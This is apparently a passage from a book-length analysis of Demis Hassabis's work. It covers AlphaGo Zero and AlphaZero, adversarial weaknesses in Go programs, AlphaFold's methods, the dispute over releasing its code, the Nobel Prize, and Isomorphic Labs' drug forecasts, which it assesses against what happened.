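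DeepMind then simplified AlphaGo. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games and used no hand-designed descriptions of the board beyond the positions of the stones. It had one network instead of two, and its search no longer played fast simulated games to the end.

It starts with random moves. In every position of a self-play game, the search produces a set of probabilities π, based on how often it visited each move. These are usually better than the network's own first guesses, p. After the game, training adjusts the network to reduce

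(z − v)² − π·log p

where z is the actual result and v is the result the network predicted. (The full version adds a small penalty on large weights.) The first term improves the network's judgement of positions, and the second pulls its first guesses towards what the search found. The next round of search then starts from better guesses, and so on.

After three days of training and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the version that had played Lee. It ran on 4 of Google's AI chips, while the older program had used 48. DeepMind also trained a larger version for 40 days. The ratings below are from the same paper.

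| Version | Learned from human games? | Best-known result | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | 5–0 against Fan Hui | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 4–1 against Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 3–0 against Ke Jie | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero without search | No | | 3,055 |

The table suggests that most of AlphaGo Zero's improvement over AlphaGo Lee came from better engineering. AlphaGo Master, which used human games but had the same network design and learning method as Zero, was already 1,119 points above Lee, and Zero added only 327 more. The 100–0 score is therefore weaker evidence than people often claim that human knowledge was holding the program back. It is still striking that dropping the human games did not weaken the program.

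*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a more general program. It no longer relied on the symmetry of the Go board, and it used nearly the same settings for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), with a separate network trained for each. In 100 games of chess against Stockfish, a champion program, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It won 90 games and lost 8 against the shogi champion Elmo, and at Go it beat the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40. In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million.

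AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, but it used 5,000 chips to generate games during that time. One chip would have needed more than two years to generate them. The match also gave each program exactly one minute per move, so neither could save time for hard positions. AlphaZero's lasting result is its generality. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits it as the first program to show that one design could be both general and strong.

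### Silver's part and Hassabis's

David Silver, who had co-founded Elixir Studios with Hassabis, led the project. Silver had published research on computer Go years before AlphaGo. According to a University of Alberta timeline, he advised DeepMind from its beginnings and became its full-time head of reinforcement learning in 2013. He and Aja Huang share first authorship of the 2016 paper, and its statement of contributions lists Silver as contributing to the search, the networks, the management and the writing.

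Hassabis chose Go as a goal, backed the project with DeepMind's people and money, and was the senior author of the 2016 paper. Its author contributions statement lists him among the six people who "managed and advised on the project" and the four who wrote the paper, but not among those who designed the search or the networks. The AlphaGo Zero paper lists him only among the managers and advisers. AlphaGo is therefore good evidence that Hassabis can pick a problem that is about to become solvable, something he had failed to do with *Republic*. According to the 2016 paper, people had thought a win over a professional was at least a decade away.

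### Hassabis's lessons, ten years on

In March 2026, on the tenth anniversary of the Seoul match, *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026) set out lessons from AlphaGo, including one about creativity. Hassabis wrote that with move 37, the program went beyond imitating experts and found a new strategy.

The search rule makes this plausible. A move that people rarely play starts with a small P and so a small bonus, but the bonus grows as the search visits other moves. Once the search tries the move, a high Q can keep the search returning to it. AlphaGo could therefore play against the human habits it had learned. Hassabis also called the move decisive, which is less certain. The professional An Younggil admired Lee's reply and thought that control of the game changed hands several times before the endgame.

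A single move picked out afterwards is weak evidence of discovery. AlphaGo Zero's training is stronger evidence because it can be followed over millions of games. The program found many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, then came to prefer variations that nobody had known. This was real discovery, but within a fixed game. Hassabis accepts that limit and sets a harder test, which is to "invent a game as deep and elegant" as Go. The test is generous to his critics, but it would be hard to judge because people took centuries to find out how deep Go is.

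His other main lesson was that learning and search work best together, and the evidence for this is excellent. AlphaGo Zero's network alone was slightly weaker than the program that beat Fan Hui, and search added more than 2,000 Elo points. Hassabis said DeepMind pioneered this combination, which is fair for deep networks at this scale. But earlier Go programs had used patterns learned from expert games to guide Monte Carlo tree search, as the 2016 paper acknowledges.

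He was less careful about how far the method reaches. He wrote that AlphaZero taught itself to master "any 2-player perfect information game", meaning one in which both players can see everything. The 2017 paper reported tests on three such games. In June, according to the transcript McDowell published, he told his Stanford audience that AlphaGo was "maybe the start of the modern AI era". That is hard to reconcile with his surprise at how well transformers worked.

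### Exact rules and blind spots

Go suits this method unusually well. AlphaGo Zero had a perfect copy of the rules, so it could work out the exact result of any sequence of moves, and each game ended with a clear winner. It could also play millions of games without risk. A company deciding whether to launch a product has none of these advantages. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, learned to plan without being given the rules, but it still needed a score to learn from.

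Even in Go, a superhuman program can have exploitable weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest public Go program, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does. They trained an opponent purely to beat it, with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponent played Go so badly that amateurs could beat it, but it won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting.

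The opponent lured KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late. More search helped, but even with ten million visits per move, KataGo still lost 72% of the time. To train the opponent, the researchers needed to run KataGo's network as often as they liked. Once found, though, the trick also worked on other Go programs, and human experts could copy it without a computer's help.

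Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried three defences against the ring trick, and new attacks beat all of them. Training the program on examples of the trick stopped the original attacker completely, but after a little more training the attacker was winning again, in 92% of games. Nine rounds of attack and defence did not remove the weakness, and neither did a different kind of network. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play itself, since a program that plays only itself never faces an opponent without its blind spots.

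None of this work tested AlphaGo itself, which DeepMind never released, but AlphaGo and related programs probably share the weakness. Wang and colleagues describe separate work in which an attacker won 65% of games against a replica of AlphaZero, playing at a setting they estimate was at least as strong as a top-200 professional. This complicates the lesson about creativity, because the same kind of training that finds moves no professional had thought of can also produce a program that misses a capture a novice could learn to see, and a long record of wins doesn't reveal this weakness.

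### What present systems still use

Hassabis names AlphaProof as AlphaGo's most direct descendant. It searches for mathematical proofs using a language model and AlphaZero's methods. In 2024, AlphaProof and a geometry program together reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Formal proof resembles Go in that the rules are exact and a computer can check whether an attempt has succeeded. AlphaEvolve, which searches for better computer programs, is similar when it can run and score its candidates.

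The link to general-purpose models is less direct. These models first learn from human writing, as the policy network first learned from human games, and developers then improve them by reinforcement learning, often on problems with answers that a computer can check. Many also take longer on harder questions, usually by writing out more reasoning, which need not involve a tree of moves or a separate value network. Hassabis says only that the latest Gemini models use "some of the techniques" from AlphaGo and AlphaZero, without specifying which. He also expects AlphaGo's search and planning to be critical for AGI.

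His anniversary essay moves directly from the win in Seoul to AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold also had a clear target, since laboratories can measure a protein's shape, but it had no opponent and did not use AlphaGo's tree search.

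## AlphaFold, the Nobel Prize and Isomorphic Labs

Proteins do much of the chemical work in living cells. Each is a chain of amino acids, usually of 20 kinds, that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can cheaply read the order of amino acids, called the sequence, from DNA, but measuring a shape can take years of laboratory work. Protein structure prediction means computing the shape from the sequence instead.

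The chemist Christian Anfinsen found that a protein he had unfolded returned to the same shape every time, and he concluded in 1961 that a protein's amino acid sequence alone determines its structure. But a computer cannot find that structure by trying every possible shape. If each of the 99 links in a chain of 100 amino acids could take only three positions, the chain would have 3^99, or about 10^47, possible shapes.

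By the early 1990s several groups had reported rapid progress in predicting protein structures. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) says some of them may have been "predicting" structures they already knew. In 1994 John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis started a blind test, the Critical Assessment of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP), which runs every two years. The organisers collect sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published. Research groups send in predictions, and assessors compare these with the measured shapes without knowing who sent what.

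CASP's main score is the global distance test (GDT). Assessors lay the predicted chain over the measured one and calculate the percentage of residues (the amino acids in the chain) within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. The score is the average of the four percentages, so 60, 80, 95 and 100 per cent give a GDT of 83.75. A score of 20 is close to random, 50 means the overall fold is right, and above 80 the details are increasingly right too. Moult informally considers a score of about 90 to match laboratory work, though Lupas and colleagues put the threshold at 95.

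### From AlphaFold to AlphaFold 2

CASP scores barely improved between 2002 and 2016, then rose again once researchers got better at using clues from evolution. Related species carry slightly different versions of the same protein. If two residues touch in the folded shape, a change in one often goes with a compensating change in the other, so positions that change together are probably close together.

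DeepMind first entered CASP in 2018. Its program, AlphaFold, used a neural network to predict the distances between residues, and a separate step then adjusted a chain until it matched those distances. AlphaFold won, but it gave the best model for only about a third of the targets, and Lupas and colleagues call its performance more incremental than transformational.

AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind entered in 2020, was a completely different program. The median GDT on the hardest targets, those with no detectable relative of known shape, rose from about 59 to 87.0. Across all targets it was 92.4, according to DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020). CASP also adds up how far each group beats the average on each target. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* reports that AlphaFold 2 scored 244.0 on that measure and the runner-up 92.1.

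The lead was so large that one assessor said the still-anonymous group was either close to solving the problem or had cheated. Lupas's laboratory could check using X-ray data on a microbe's receptor. It had held the data for almost a decade but could not turn them into a structure without a good starting model. With AlphaFold 2's prediction as that model, the team solved the structure easily. This is stronger evidence than the contest score because nobody had known the structure beforehand.

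### How AlphaFold 2 works

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes the method. The program starts from a protein's sequence and searches databases for evolutionarily related sequences. It lines these up in a table with a row for each sequence and a column for each position in the chain. It uses a second table, with an entry for every pair of residues, to work out how the residues sit relative to each other. It can also use measured structures of related proteins, if any exist.

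Both tables then pass through 48 neural network blocks, each of which uses information from one table to update the other. If positions 12 and 80 tend to change together in the sequence table, the network can update their entry in the pair table to suggest that they are close. The pair table in turn influences which parts of the sequence table get more weight. The network also updates the pair table using triangles of three residues, since the lengths of two sides limit the length of the third. If residues A and B are 5 ångströms apart and B and C are 6 apart, then A and C cannot be more than 11 apart.

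Next, a structure module places the atoms. It treats each residue as a rigid piece with its own position and orientation, and all the pieces start at the same point. The module then moves and turns them step by step, guided by the pair table. It allows breaks in the chain during this process so that it can improve every part of the protein at once, without the movement of one part shifting the others.

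The program feeds the result back in and runs the network again. To see how the prediction changed, Jumper and colleagues trained extra modules that produced a structure after each block, giving 192 intermediate structures over four passes. One protein reached its final shape within the first few blocks, but the network kept rearranging parts of ORF8, a difficult coronavirus protein, almost to the end.

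AlphaFold 2 also predicts its own accuracy for each residue, on a scale from 0 to 100. The team compared these scores with the true accuracy on 10,795 protein chains newer than the training data. The correlation was 0.76, and a chain with a predicted score of 90 had a true score of about 89 on average. Biologists can therefore see which parts of a prediction to trust.

The training data came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of measured structures. The team trained a network on these, used it to predict the shapes of about 350,000 proteins whose structures were unknown, and kept the high-confidence predictions. It then trained a new network from scratch, drawing three-quarters of the examples from those predictions and the rest from measured structures. This is a little like AlphaGo's self-play, except that AlphaFold needed measured structures to start.

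### AlphaFold 3 and the dispute over its code

AlphaFold 2 mainly predicted proteins on their own. AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs published in May 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules, which include most drugs. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) explains that the new system relies much less on the table of related sequences. It replaces the old structure module with a diffusion model, the kind of network many image generators use. The diffusion model starts with atoms in random positions and removes the randomness in steps until a structure appears.

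The team tested AlphaFold 3 on 428 measured pairs of a protein and a small molecule, counting a prediction as correct if the molecule was within 2 ångströms of its true position. It did far better than Vina, a standard program for this task, although Vina was given the protein's measured shape. For single proteins, the improvement over AlphaFold 2 is small. On 12 such targets from the 2024 CASP, AlphaFold 2 averaged a GDT of 82.5 and the public AlphaFold 3 server averaged 83.0, according to *Boosting AlphaFold protein tertiary structure prediction through MSA engineering*.

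*Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper without the program's code, although DeepMind had released the code for AlphaFold 2. Researchers instead got a web server for non-commercial use. In GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst*, the biologist Stephanie Wankowicz summed up colleagues' reaction to the paper's claims: "We can't test them. We can't reproduce them." She and others wrote a protest letter that more than 1,000 scientists signed, and critics accused *Nature* of bending its rules for a large company.

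The journal's editor appeared to suggest that biosecurity was the reason, according to ASBMB's *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*. DeepMind at first gave a commercial reason, saying that the server balanced access for research against the company's business interests, according to a *Nature* report quoted in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*. Isomorphic Labs was using the program to look for drugs, and Hassabis was chief executive of both companies. After several hundred scientists signed the letter, DeepMind promised to release the program within six months, and it did so in November. Anyone may use the code non-commercially, but at its release only academics could get the trained network, on request.

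### Reach and limits

DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute run a free database of AlphaFold 2's predictions. It covers about 200 million proteins, nearly all those catalogued, while laboratories have measured around 200,000 structures. Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021) found in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* that, after decades of effort, measured structures covered only 17% of the residues in human proteins, while AlphaFold 2 gave confident predictions for 58%. By December 2025 more than 3.3 million researchers in over 190 countries had used the database, and in 2026 it began to include pairs of proteins.

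That leaves 42% of residues without a confident prediction. Many of these belong to disordered regions, which have no fixed shape, so a low confidence score can be correct. AlphaFold 3 introduced a new problem because it uses a diffusion model, and such models tend to invent plausible structure where none exists. Abramson and colleagues greatly reduced this problem by training the model partly on predictions from an earlier version, which represented disordered regions as long loose loops. A later review, *AlphaFold3*, still lists moving, flexible and disordered regions among the model's weaknesses.

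AlphaFold 2 also relies on comparing a protein's sequence with those of its evolutionary relatives. Its accuracy drops substantially when it has fewer than about 30 related sequences, and it does poorly on proteins that get their shape mostly from contact with other proteins. Lupas and colleagues concluded that it had solved the basic problem for most folded proteins, but had not worked out how a protein reaches its shape, how it moves or what it binds to.

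AlphaFold 2 could not have been built without other people's measurements. It was trained on roughly 170,000 public protein structures, and Rothman (2023), in *Starting at Go*, gives decades of experimental work a share of the credit. Experiments are still necessary because a confident prediction can be wrong and usually shows only one of the shapes a moving protein takes.

### The Nobel Prize and Jumper's part

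The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry to David Baker of the University of Washington "for computational protein design", and the other half jointly to Hassabis and John Jumper "for protein structure prediction" (*They cracked the code for proteins’ amazing structures*, 2024). Hassabis therefore received a quarter of the prize. Baker won for creating proteins that do not exist in nature, starting with one he published in 2003. Earlier in 2024, Hassabis was knighted for services to artificial intelligence.

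The Academy's background paper, *They have revealed proteins’ secrets through computing and artificial intelligence* (2024), describes the roles of Hassabis and Jumper. Hassabis took DeepMind into the field and entered the 2018 contest. Afterwards the team tried to improve the first AlphaFold but got stuck. Jumper, who had simulated proteins before and during a doctorate in theoretical physics, had recently joined and had ideas for how to proceed. DeepMind promoted him, and he and Hassabis led the redesign together.

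The 2021 AlphaFold paper lists Jumper first among its 34 authors and Hassabis last. According to its contributions statement, both led the research, and Jumper, but not Hassabis, was among those who developed the network. Hassabis had a larger role in AlphaFold than in AlphaGo, where he was one of several managers and advisers. He chose the problem, kept funding the work after the first design stalled, and put a recent recruit in charge. The key scientific ideas seem to have come mostly from Jumper and the team.

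Jumper left for Anthropic in June 2026. Hassabis told staff in August that he would spend more time at Isomorphic Labs, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*.

### What Isomorphic Labs does

Hassabis founded Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to use protein structure prediction to develop medicines. Most drugs work by attaching to a protein and changing what it does. Chemists who know the protein's shape can look for a pocket on its surface and design a molecule to fit. They can use AlphaFold 2 to predict the shape and AlphaFold 3 to predict how a molecule would attach to it.

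Chemists also need to know how tightly the molecule binds. At room temperature, an error of 1.4 kilocalories per mole in the binding energy, less than many single hydrogen bonds contribute, changes the predicted concentration needed to occupy half the target by a factor of ten. A good drug must also dissolve, reach the right tissue and not poison the patient. Most importantly, blocking the protein has to help against the disease, which a structure cannot show.

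Isomorphic's own system, the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine (IsoDDE), tackles some of these problems. According to the company's February 2026 technical report, IsoDDE doubled AlphaFold 3's performance on a test with molecules unlike those in its training data, predicted binding strength more accurately than slower physics-based methods, and found new pockets from a protein's sequence alone. IsoDDE is proprietary, so outside scientists cannot check these results as they could with AlphaFold 2.

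In October the company's president, Max Jaderberg, gave an account of its first five years. 新智元's *哈萨比斯嫡系交卷！AI用几天打穿10的60次方化学宇宙，制药业迎“iPhone时刻* (2026) summarises it enthusiastically. There are perhaps 10^60 possible drug-like small molecules, and drug companies usually screen fixed collections of between 10^5 and 10^9. IsoDDE instead generates candidates and improves them over several rounds, which takes days. It does not examine all 10^60, but a guided search can find molecules that are in no company's collection. Jaderberg said that laboratory tests had confirmed some of the designs. That is encouraging, although drug candidates usually fail at later stages.

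Large drug companies and investors are taking the work seriously. Novartis and Eli Lilly signed deals in January 2024 worth up to nearly $3 billion, most of it payable only if the projects succeed. Johnson & Johnson followed in January 2026. In November MSD, known in the United States as Merck, agreed to combine its cancer data with IsoDDE (Robinson, *MSD & Isomorphic Labs Partner on Oncology AI Drug Discovery*, 2026). Isomorphic raised another $5 billion the same month, bringing its total to $7.7 billion over three rounds (MoveTheNeedle.news, *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach*, 2026). When it announced the funding, Isomorphic Labs (2026) reported positive results in cancer and immunology from preclinical studies, which come before any test in people.

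### Hassabis's forecasts about drugs and disease

Hassabis has given dates both for Isomorphic's first human trials and for the end of disease.

- January 2025, at the World Economic Forum in Davos: he hoped to have AI-designed drugs in trials by the end of that year. Isomorphic missed this date.
- April 2025, on the American television programme *60 Minutes*: AI might help to end all disease within the next decade or so, which points to about 2035. This has not fallen due.
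- January 2026, again in Davos: first trials by the end of 2026. On 24 November the first test in people was still to come, according to WATTBA's *Nobelprijswinnaar Hassabis wil met AI alle ziektes uitbannen* (2026), so Isomorphic would have to start within weeks to meet this one.

A delay of a year or so is normal in drug development and is little evidence of whether the drugs will work. But Hassabis controls the company and could see its progress, and he was still too optimistic by at least 11 months when forecasting only 11 months ahead. In the November funding announcement he spoke of moving the first programmes towards trials but gave no date.

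Another company, Insilico Medicine, is much further along. On 9 September 2026 it gave the first patient a dose in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring. Phase 3 is usually the last stage before approval. Insilico used AI both to pick the target protein and to design the molecule, and calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI ("Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3...", September 2026). In an earlier trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost an average of 20. Each group had fewer than 20 patients, so Phase 3 could still fail.

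The comparison is a little unfair to Isomorphic, because Insilico started seven years earlier, but it shows how long the later stages take even for a drug that AI helped to design. Insilico first tested rentosertib in volunteers around the end of 2021, and the lead investigator of the new trial expects approval in three to four years if all goes well. That would be about eight years after the first volunteer test. At the same pace, a drug that Isomorphic first tested in early 2027 would reach patients around 2035.

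More than 90% of drug candidates fail, according to 新智元. If each of Isomorphic's candidates had an independent 10% chance of success, there would be a 35% chance (0.9^10) that the first ten all failed. Better design should improve those odds, and AI may shorten the trials. But the 2035 forecast would require cures for thousands of diseases by about the time Isomorphic would get its first drug approved if it moved at Insilico's pace.
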